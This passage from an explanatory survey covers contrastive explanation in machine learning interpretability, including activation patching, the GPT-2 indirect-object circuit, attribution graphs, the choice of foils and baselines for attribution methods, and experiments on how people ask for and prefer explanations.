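Here a is the state, and the gradient of LD with respect to a is computed in the corrupted run. Suppose a state has two entries, (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.8, 5). The estimated change is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 5 = 1.6, which would raise the logit difference from −2 to −0.4 and restore 32%. The second entry has a much larger gradient but contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs. This is the baseline gradient method from the section on input attribution, applied to an internal state instead of the input, with a real second prompt as the baseline.

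The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates it is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position. It approximates the effects of real patches decently for small parts of the network, such as single heads, but badly for the whole residual stream. Nanda therefore recommends using it to narrow the search, then checking the leading candidates with real patches.

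### Two contrasts in one experiment

A patching experiment compares the fact with a foil token in its metric, and the original prompt with a corrupted one in its inputs. Researchers choose the metric and the corrupted prompt separately, and each choice can change the result.

We can illustrate this with the occupation classifier by treating its four clues as the states to copy. The clean biography mentions a degree, teeth and operating. One corrupted biography mentions only operating, and the other is the clean biography with a hospital added.

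| Corrupted biography | Foil in the metric | Copy degree | Copy teeth | Copy "no hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only operating | Surgeon | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only operating | Accountant | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hospital added | Surgeon | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing the foil from "surgeon" to "accountant" gives the degree half the credit. Changing the second biography makes the teeth irrelevant, because both biographies now mention them. The mention of operating never restores any of the logit difference, because it appears in all three biographies, although it lowers the lead of "dentist" over "surgeon" by 2.5 points. The fourth combination, an added hospital with "accountant" as the foil, has no result because the logit difference is 6.5 for both biographies, which leaves nothing to restore.

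The second input makes the experiment a version of Miller's congruent question, "Why P here but Q there?" The answer is a state that differs between the two runs and affects the output. The second run is the second case that Lipton's difference condition requires. In the first row of the table, patching selects the teeth and not the degree, as Miller's definition did for the same two biographies.

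The match is complete only if the model answers the second prompt with the foil token, as it does with "Rome" for the Colosseum. In the second row, the metric uses "accountant" as the foil, but the classifier labels the second biography "surgeon". The result then shows which differences between the biographies affect the classifier's choice between "dentist" and "accountant".

The second contrast can also occur without the first. A reward model, which developers use to train other models, gives an answer a single score, so there is no foil token. *reward-lens* (2026) patches such models using pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected, to explain why one answer scored higher than the other.

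### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known circuit in a language model. A circuit is a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. This one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the missing name, "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, averaged 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

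Their second prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and neither of the first two names was the obvious answer. To find the heads that act directly on the output, they used a method they called path patching, replacing only what each head sent straight to the logits and leaving its effects on other heads unchanged. They then worked backwards and looked for the heads that influenced these.

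In the circuit they describe, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on its position. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject, here "John") use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from making very confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

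The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average outputs on the three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high score does not show that a circuit is complete. The researchers also looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

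The metric also limits what the circuit explains. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so roughly half the probability went to words other than the two names. The experiment does not address why the model preferred "Mary" to any of those words. The three-name prompts do not address this either. They have the same grammar as the originals, so fixing a head at its average over them preserves any signal that a name should come next.

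### How the results depend on the contrast

Changing the second prompt changes what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. They suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find out how the model selects which fact to recall.

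Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and patching groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, which fitted an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its middle layers. Across different group sizes, this peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped words.

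On the task with two names, noise and word swaps also identified different heads. With noise, one head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared harmful. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, and they suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text. Neither kind of corruption revealed more than one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Wang and colleagues had needed path patching and a lot of manual inspection to find all three.

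The metric also affects which heads are detected. With swapped names, the logit difference revealed both negative name movers, but probability revealed only one. A corrupted prompt usually leaves the correct name with little probability, so a head that lowers it further can do so only slightly.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that a patch can score well on it by damaging the model. In the example with Paris and Rome, the corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit 2 higher than "Paris". A patch that erased this preference would raise the difference from −2 to 0 and appear to restore 40%, even though it had restored no information about Paris. They advise checking the two logits separately.

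Scores for a finished circuit are just as sensitive. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally scored 87%. When they cut the connections outside the circuit instead of disabling whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, although cutting connections was arguably closer to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they replaced states at every word position instead of only where the circuit did not use them, and some combinations of settings produced scores below 0%.

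Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 100% of the model's logit difference. If we compute a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave their circuit lower scores than averaging the percentages would have. The average also obscured large differences between prompts, some of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

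Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny model whose program they knew exactly. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's signal with the signal from another input therefore has no effect, which makes the connection seem to be outside the circuit. But replacing the signal with zeros removes the position and breaks the program, so the connection does belong. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the methods.

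The same choice arises in the Mary and John example. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and averages for those who take that for granted. A circuit is therefore correct only relative to a comparison, but some circuits are still better than others. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether circuits beat the full model on at least half of the inputs, as an equivalent circuit should. None of the circuits from trained models passed, and all except the one for indirect objects were much worse than the full model at their tasks.

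Later work has tried to make the comparisons more careful. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticizes methods that treat a component as equally relevant at every position in the text. The name movers, for example, act at the last word. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines 13 search algorithms and six diagnostic tests in one software library so researchers can compare circuits under the same conditions. But much of the evidence still comes from one small model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again uses GPT-2 small and the two-name task, partly because so much earlier work is available for comparison.

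### Circuits made of learned features

A single attention head or MLP can have many unrelated functions, so knowing that it is important may not reveal what it contributed. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express each internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, such as the end of a plural subject.

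Samuel Marks and colleagues used such features to build sparse feature circuits. They started from pairs of contrasting prompts and used gradients, as in attribution patching, to estimate which features account for the difference in the output. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list subject-verb agreement and gender bias among the topics that Marks and colleagues studied. To study agreement, one could compare "The key" with "The keys" and measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This method still contrasts two inputs and two outputs, but the explanation can now be "because the subject is plural" instead of the number of an attention head.

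Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, need only one prompt. They replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. They draw an attribution graph, in which the weight of each connection is the source feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its link to the target. They hold attention and normalization fixed for the prompt and add correction terms for the substitute's errors, so the inputs to each feature add up exactly. A person can often label the nodes in these graphs, unlike those in the relevance graphs of Tan and colleagues, which are whole hidden states.

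By default, an attribution graph explains why the model favoured its most likely outputs on one prompt, without a second input or a named foil. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completed with "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". Both paths help to explain why the model answered "basketball". If the foil is "football", most of the first path should cancel out, leaving Jordan's name as the reason. The first path matters again if the foil is not a sport.

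Users can specify such a foil in Hanna and colleagues' software by choosing the difference between two logits as the target. By default, the software explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Choosing a difference leaves the connections between features unchanged but changes the connections to the output, and therefore which features remain when the software prunes the graph to a readable size. The target can also be something other than a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a linear probe, which measures how strongly an internal state expresses some concept.

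Setting the difference between two outputs as the target contrasts the outputs but not the inputs, and some explanations need both contrasts. The graphs show only active features, but a model may produce an output because a feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. To explain why a model answered a question about Michael Jordan instead of declining, we would have to cite a feature missing from the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they expect such pairs to be important in future work. As in Lipton's difference condition, they needed a second case to show which inactive feature mattered.

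Holding attention fixed also prevents the graph from explaining why the model attended to one token rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose answer B to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the output to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, in the Mary and John example, the method would show that the model copied "Mary", but not how the S-inhibition heads had directed attention away from "John". Hanna and colleagues mention newer work that tries to add attention to the graphs.

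The graphs are also approximations. When run on its own, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The corrected version for a single prompt matches the model's output by construction, so the match does not prove that it works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppressed features in the original model to check the graphs' predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

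### An answer or a whole mechanism?

A circuit found by patching can reasonably be treated as the answer to one question, set by the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between the clean prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted prompt "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the two people, but miss those that recognize a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country. Nanda says that patching is designed to leave out what the prompts share. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) goes further and argues that identifying a circuit means finding heads that are active on positive examples but not on negative ones. That standard would exclude any head the model needs for both.

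The omission is useful. In *how to think about activation patching*, Nanda describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which are active on any one input. A list of everything that contributed to "Germany" would include the circuits for English grammar, which wouldn't help someone who asked about Merkel and Biden.

A full description of the mechanism would contain the answers for every foil and every second input. The three formulas of the occupation classifier are such a description. We can calculate every figure in the table of patched biographies from them, but we could not recover the formulas from one row. Combining many patching experiments might not produce a full description either, because patching one head at a time can miss backup heads, which act only when other heads fail.

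Ameisen and colleagues regard a description that holds for every prompt as the ultimate aim of circuit research, but acknowledge that each of their graphs describes only one prompt. Their study of addition shows that even a partial mechanism can answer several contrastive questions. To calculate 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The last-digit path explains why the model answered 95 rather than 98, and the paths for size should explain why it answered 95 rather than 65.

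Experiments partly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, adding 6 to 6 would have led to 92, but the model answered 91.

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The circuit therefore helped them predict behavior outside the comparison they had used to find it, although they concede that someone could have found the trick without it. The S-inhibition heads also now attended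 to the second "Mary", which the original prompts could not have revealed because none of them repeated that name.

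## Where the foil comes from

When GPT-2 completed the sentence about Mary and John, the foil was obvious because the sentence named only two people. Most questions about a model's output have many possible foils, and people seldom say which one they mean. An explanation system therefore needs a rule for choosing one.

| Source of the foil | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user names it | A user who knows the possible outputs | No input may produce it |
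| Runner-up class | A score for every class | The user may have expected another class |
| Nearest class in input space | A search and a distance measure | A different distance can give a different foil |
| All other classes, weighted by probability | A probability for every class | Unlikely classes hardly count |
| Correct answer | A developer who knows it | It works only for mistakes |
| Prediction of what the user expected | Information about the user | The prediction may be wrong |

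When there are few classes, the simplest way to choose the foil is to ask the user. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, suggest either doing that or giving a separate explanation for each foil. Neither works well with 200 bird species, because someone puzzled by the label "groove-billed ani" may not know the name of any similar bird and would not want to read 199 explanations.

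For the dentist biography, the runner-up and the nearest class are both "surgeon", but in other cases they can differ. In a linear classifier, the distance from an input to a tie between two classes is their logit difference divided by the length of their contrast direction. Suppose class A trails the fact by 1 logit and its contrast direction has length 2, while class B trails by 2 logits and its contrast direction has length 10. A is the runner-up, but a search for the smallest change would reach B first, because the tie with B is 0.2 away and the tie with A is 0.5 away.

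For their user study, Yin and Neubig took half of their word pairs from words that GPT-2 often confuses. For each pair, they added up the probability GPT-2 gave to one word wherever the other was correct, and they chose the pairs with the highest totals. These contrasts are hard for the model in general, but they may not be the interesting ones in a particular sentence.

The correct answer is the natural foil for debugging. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a classifier labelled a news story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the classifier labelled the story correctly. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the mistake. With language models, the correct answer may not correspond to a single token, which is one reason Tan and colleagues had to leave out most of the failures they collected. The pair of tokens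 being contrasted also depends on how the model reaches its answer. When Tan and colleagues let the model reason in writing first, the pair changed in 4 of 21 cases.

### Baselines are foils too

Many attribution methods don't require the user to specify a foil, but they still compare the input with something. Integrated gradients compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The attributions add up to the difference in the model's score, f(x) − f(x′), so they explain why the score is f(x) rather than f(x′). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that changing the baseline therefore changes the question the method answers.

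A baseline is a second input, comparable to what *Rethinking Explanations* calls an entity foil. The foils in the table are concept foils, which are other outputs for the same input.

Methods based on Shapley values, which divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game, also need a second input as a reference. They start from the reference, change its features one at a time to match the input being explained, and record how much each change moves the score. Because the result can depend on the order of the changes, they average over all possible orders.

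Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the example of a moving company whose model recommends applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. Consider an applicant who is both, and who therefore scores 1. The attributions depend on whom we compare him with:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
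| Man, not a good lifter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the score rises only once both features have changed, so each feature gets the credit in the order where it changes second. In the second row, the reference applicant is already male, so lifting gets all the credit. Both reference applicants score 0, so the question in both cases is "Why recommended rather than rejected?" The foil output alone therefore doesn't determine the attribution. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find it in the first row and miss it in the second, although the model rejects every woman.

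Merrick and Taly show that several popular methods average over many such references and differ mainly in how they choose them. In their imaginary pool of applicants, 10% are like the woman in the table, 40% are like the man, and 50% are men who lift well. KernelSHAP draws its references from this pool and attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Another method, IME, treats all four combinations of the features as equally likely and attributes 0.375 to each feature.

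The choice also matters with real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, and examined a high-income applicant who was rejected because of a predicted risk of 0.28. Income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the risk when the applicant was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively when the comparison was with accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications, so most of the full group had been rejected too, and only the comparison with accepted applicants explains why this application was rejected rather than accepted.

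Averaging can also hide a feature's importance. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals on average, against 47 for the temperature. Yet the time of day had the largest effect in more than 60% of the comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so the effects mostly cancelled out. They suggest grouping references that produce similar attributions, much as Yin and Neubig grouped foils.

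No baseline is neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that zeros are a common default baseline but a poor one for images, where black pixels are themselves features, and that the average of many inputs may look like none of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that average over a set of baselines. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline but risks the same cancellation as with the bicycles.

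The alternative is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends comparing a patient's data with a healthy version of the same data. If the two differ only in the signs of disease, all the attribution goes to those signs, because integrated gradients gives no attribution to a feature whose value is the same in both. In practice, a program has to generate the healthy version, and any other change it makes can also receive attribution.

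A test of faithfulness may not show which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical processes, compared a baseline of zeros with each sample's own average. The faithfulness scores were similar, but on one sample the two attributions differed greatly. Both can be faithful because they answer different questions, so the paper advises developers to report the baseline along with the attribution.

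### When the reader has another foil in mind

An explanation can be correct for one foil and mislead a reader who is thinking of another, as in the example of Elizabeth and the door. Jacovi and Goldberg connect this problem with social attribution, the human habit of reading beliefs and intentions into behaviour. People do this with models too, and interpret an explanation according to the reasoning they imagine behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that an explanation should be faithful and also work the way its readers will assume it does. They hold that readers understand every explanation against some foil, even if the method doesn't define one. LIME, for example, compares a text with many altered copies of it, but some of these are not natural language, so a reader is unlikely to have them in mind.

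The occupation classifier shows how the mismatch can produce false beliefs. A program might take "surgeon" as the foil and explain "dentist" by the absence of a hospital. A user who expected "accountant" might then conclude that mentioning a hospital would have made "accountant" more likely, but the accountant formula doesn't include hospitals. If the program instead takes "accountant" as the foil, the degree contributes 3 points towards "dentist", and a user who was thinking of "surgeon" might wrongly conclude that a medical degree also favours "dentist" over "surgeon". Both explanations are faithful, so checking them against the model would not reveal the problem.

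Anyone who hears Willie Sutton's answer knows enough about banks and robbers to work out which foil he had in mind, and so can tell that he misunderstood the question. Users of an unfamiliar model often don't know enough about it to work out the foil behind an explanation. The easiest remedy is to state the foil in the answer, as in "dentist rather than surgeon, because the biography does not mention a hospital".

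### How people work out an unstated foil

A system could also try to infer the foil, as people do in conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg tested three ideas about how people infer it. Listeners might choose the event they had most expected beforehand (prior expectation), the one most similar to what happened (closeness), or the one they think could have happened instead, now that they know what happened (hindsight expectation).

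Researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The possible foils were that Frank opened it, that Sally left it closed, and that Sally turned on the air conditioning. The versions differed in who wanted cooler air, which method worked better, and whether it was hotter inside or outside.

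Each participant read all 15 vignettes but answered only one type of question. One group of 51 chose what the questioner had meant. The other groups, of 48 to 52 people, judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The researchers tested how well the other groups' choices predicted the foils the first group chose.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained (R²) |
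|---|---|
| Prior expectation | .33 |
| Closeness | .37 |
| Hindsight expectation | .67 |
| All three together | .72 |

Hindsight was the best predictor by a wide margin, and closeness had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for the other two. The percentages for each vignette must add up to 100 and so are not independent, so the researchers also analyzed the individual choices. Hindsight again did best. Closeness did better than treating the three foils as equally likely, but prior expectation did worse.

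One version of the window scenario suggests that seeing what happened can change which alternative seems relevant. Only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and it is hotter outside than inside. Beforehand, a reader might expect Sally to leave the window closed. Once she has opened it, she presumably wants to cool the room, perhaps as a favour to Frank, and the puzzle is why she did not use the air conditioning.

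The advantage of hindsight may be partly due to wording. The hindsight question asked what could have happened "instead", a word that also appeared in every foil the first group could choose. The study also had no real questioner, so it shows how people interpret a question but not whether they are right. Participants chose from only three prepared foils, and they read the questions, so they could not hear which word a speaker would stress. All the questions were about what a person did, and questions about a classifier's output may work differently.

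Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, 50 times for each vignette and type of question. The table shows how often a model's most common foil matched people's, and how well the model's own hindsight judgments predicted its choices.

| Model | Matches with people, out of 15 | R² for hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | .31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | .37 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | .16 |
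| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | .03 |

Random guessing would match about five times. The two larger models did much better, but their choices of foil were only loosely connected to what they judged could have happened instead. In the second analysis, none of the three predictors did better than assuming that all foils were equally likely, for any model. All four models have since been superseded. OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-5.2, Qwen3 has replaced Qwen2.5, and the other two date from 2023 and 2024. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. The results are weak evidence about current systems, but Besch and Gerstenberg's advice to state the foil explicitly is easy to follow.

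Some methods, such as CEM, use the nearest class as the foil by default. If people interpret questions about models as they did those in the experiment, closeness poorly predicts which foil they have in mind when they ask "Why?" The experiment also relied on human judgments of closeness, and a distance measured in pixels or table entries may match people's expectations even less well. The nearest class is still a sensible foil for an engineer who wants to know which mistake the model is closest to making.

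The foil should be the output the user expected, which may not be the runner-up, the output the model came closest to giving. Someone who knows that the person in the biography is an accountant will wonder why the model did not predict that occupation, even though the model gave "accountant" a probability of only 0.1%. A system that predicts foils therefore needs to model the user as well as the classifier. The next section describes an experiment with explanations based on such predictions.

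### Foils larger than one label

A language model can express the same idea with different tokens. Suppose it gives "book" a probability of 0.3, "film" 0.2 and "movie" 0.2. "Book" beats each of the other two, but a user who asks why the model chose a book rather than a film probably means both words. Their combined probability is 0.4, so the model actually favoured the foil, and "book" came first only because the foil was split between two tokens. For a set of foils S, a developer can replace the logit difference with

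log p_P − log Σ p_k, where the sum runs over the foils k in S

This is about 0.41 if S contains only "film" and −0.29 if it contains both words. Its gradient is the weighted contrast from the section on input attribution, limited to the foils the user means.

If the foil is a whole reply, a score can replace it, as in CELL, the method of Luss and colleagues. The foil then depends on the model that calculates the score. CELL's contradiction score corrects for false alarms by subtracting the probability this model assigns to the original reply contradicting itself.

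Choosing a foil is easier with reward models because developers often use them to compare two actual replies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the higher-scoring reply as the fact and the lower-scoring one as the foil. It trains a language model to describe behaviours that might account for the difference. It tests a description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower it. This test is close to Lipton's difference condition because the behaviour has to affect the score both where it is present and where it is missing.

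After He and colleagues trained the explainer on the results of such tests, 48.4% of the best version's descriptions passed both tests, up from 32.3% before the training. Some improvement was to be expected, since the training rewarded success on the same kind of test.

For an agent, the foil may be a different course of action. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can get it free from the kitchen with a staff card, use the machine in a colleague's office, or buy it at a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If a user asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six reasons, including that the colleague, Ann, was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched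 its own card rather than borrowing someone else's, the answer needs only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

Winikoff counts an action as a valid foil if the agent did not do it but could have done so instead of the fact. Checking this directly would mean exploring many possible sequences of actions, so the program looks for a decision where the agent could have taken another option and uses the first step of that option as the foil. For example, going to the shop stands for the whole plan of buying coffee there.

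When the user names no foil, the program finds every valid one and includes any reason that is relevant to at least one of them. For the question about the card, the answer includes all six reasons, because the program counts each as relevant to why the agent did not go to the shop. The answer covers whichever foil the user had in mind, but it is no shorter than the full explanation.

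## What experiments with people show

Arguments for contrastive explanation often combine the claims that people ask contrastive questions, explain things by contrast, prefer contrastive answers, and benefit from them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone may ask "Why P rather than Q?" and still prefer a full account of P, or may like a short answer and learn nothing from it.

### What people ask

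In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM to find out what users want to know about AI products. They showed each participant cards with typical questions, based partly on work by Lim and Dey, who had collected people's questions about software that adapts to its surroundings. Lim and Dey had treated "why" and "why not" as separate types of question, but Liao and colleagues put both on one card to save time.

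The designers often ranked the "why not" card at the top, and they recalled "why not" questions from users of every product. Users tended to ask them after an unexpected output, and Liao and colleagues interpret this as a desire to know why the expected output had not appeared. Several designers said that the available tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One complained that LIME might explain that an item of clothing would not sell because it was boot cut, without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better. Strictly, that question is about a changed input. Yet the designers ranked the card for such questions low, and only 3 of the 170 user questions in the interviews were about changed inputs.

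This is indirect evidence that people ask contrastive questions. The designers all worked for one company and were reporting what other people had asked. "Why" and "why not" shared a card, so the ranking cannot show which one users cared about. A surprised user may have a foil in mind, or may just want to know what happened. Besch and Gerstenberg's participants were able to pick a foil for someone else's question, but they picked it from a prepared list.

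There is even less evidence about language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They looked for sources to confirm the details and treated contradictions as a warning. In a larger experiment, 308 people were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with an explanation or sources. Each factual question in the first study, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, had only two possible answers and so only one foil. People who use a chatbot this way mainly need to know whether the answer is true, and a good source can show that without explaining why the model gave that answer.

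### How people explain

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested the second claim with 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. They asked some annotators to mark the words that showed why the person was, for example, a dentist, and others to mark the words that showed why the person was a dentist rather than a surgeon. Three people marked each example, and the researchers kept the words that a majority chose.

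Annotators who answered the contrastive question marked an average of 4 words, compared with 8 for those who answered the plain question. For one surgeon, only the annotators who answered the plain question marked "medical degree". A medical degree does not distinguish a surgeon from a physician, so Lipton's difference condition would predict that contrastive answers omit it.

However, people who answered different questions agreed with each other about as well as people who answered the same one. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between people who answered different questions, kappa ranged from 0.4 to 0.73, depending on the occupation. It was highest for dentists, whose biographies contain obvious clues such as "dental", and lowest for physicians, whose biographies often lack them. Eberle and colleagues conclude that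 people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

They also fine-tuned nine language models to predict the occupations, and computed attributions for the fact's logit and for the difference between the fact's and the foil's logits. Both kinds of attribution matched both sets of human highlights about equally well. In the models for which they report agreement with the highlights, the two kinds never differed by more than 0.06 over all five occupations together.

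On reviews that were either positive or negative, the two kinds of attribution had an agreement of 0.99. This is expected with only one foil. If one logit rises by as much as the other falls, the logit difference is twice the fact's logit, so both attributions rank the words in the same order. With five occupations, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.38 for the smallest T5 model to 0.93 for the largest RoBERTa model. It was higher when the model was more certain of its answer, which fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that contrast changes little when one class dominates.

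Highlighting may be too crude to reveal a contrast. For the occupation classifier, highlighting "teeth" reasonably answers both "Why dentist?" and "Why dentist rather than surgeon?" A highlight cannot show that operating counts towards "surgeon", or that the absence of a hospital counts towards "dentist". The researchers also reduced each attribution to its top few words to compare it with people's choices. This removed most of the information about how strongly each word counted and for which occupation.

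The agreement scores are also compatible with a real difference between the two kinds of explanation. Suppose one person marks 8 words in a 60-word biography, and another marks only the 4 of them that separate the fact from the foil. Their kappa is 0.63, well within the range that Eberle and colleagues found, even though the second person left out every word that supports both the fact and the foil.

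The drop from 8 words to 4 is therefore more informative than the agreement scores. It suggests that people leave out shared reasons when someone names a foil. However, the two groups' instructions also differed slightly, and only the contrastive group went through a selection round with detailed guidelines. The experiment does not show that people choose a foil when nobody names one. If they take a plain "why" to mean "rather than anything else", they have to cite more reasons, as Lipton argued.

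### What people prefer

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 698 people. Each person read one of six scenarios, in which an AI system refused them a loan, predicted a late arrival, assessed their health or recommended a film, and then ranked six explanations of the decision.

| Explanation | What it compares the user with | Length |
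|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Long |
| Counterfactual | The same user in changed circumstances | Short |
| Contrast with others | Someone who had the opposite outcome | Short |
| Contrast with the past | The same user on an occasion with the opposite outcome | Short |
| Similar case, brief | Someone who had the same outcome | Short |
| Similar case, full | Someone who had the same outcome | Long |

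Overall, people rated the complete explanation highest on every measure, including trust, usefulness and how easy the decision was to understand. The exception was the refused loan, for which they preferred both the counterfactual, which described the job and income that would have secured the loan, and the contrast with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, a comparison with the user's usual journey, without snow, did about as well as the complete explanation. A comparison with another patient also did about as well when the system diagnosed a high risk of heart trouble.

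Every contrastive explanation was also short, so the study cannot show whether participants disliked contrast or wanted more information. Length alone does not explain the ranking, since the long version of the similar-case explanation ranked second to last for trust and usefulness. Participants found the complete explanation harder to process than most of the others, but said it helped them most to understand the decision.

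Some people also disliked comparisons for personal reasons. Of the 77 who mentioned comparisons in their written comments, 13 wanted none at all and 14 did not want to be compared with others, while 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. Ahn and colleagues mostly tested answers to what Miller calls congruent questions, which compare two people or two occasions. An applicant may resent being compared with a more successful applicant, but is unlikely to resent a comparison between two possible outputs.

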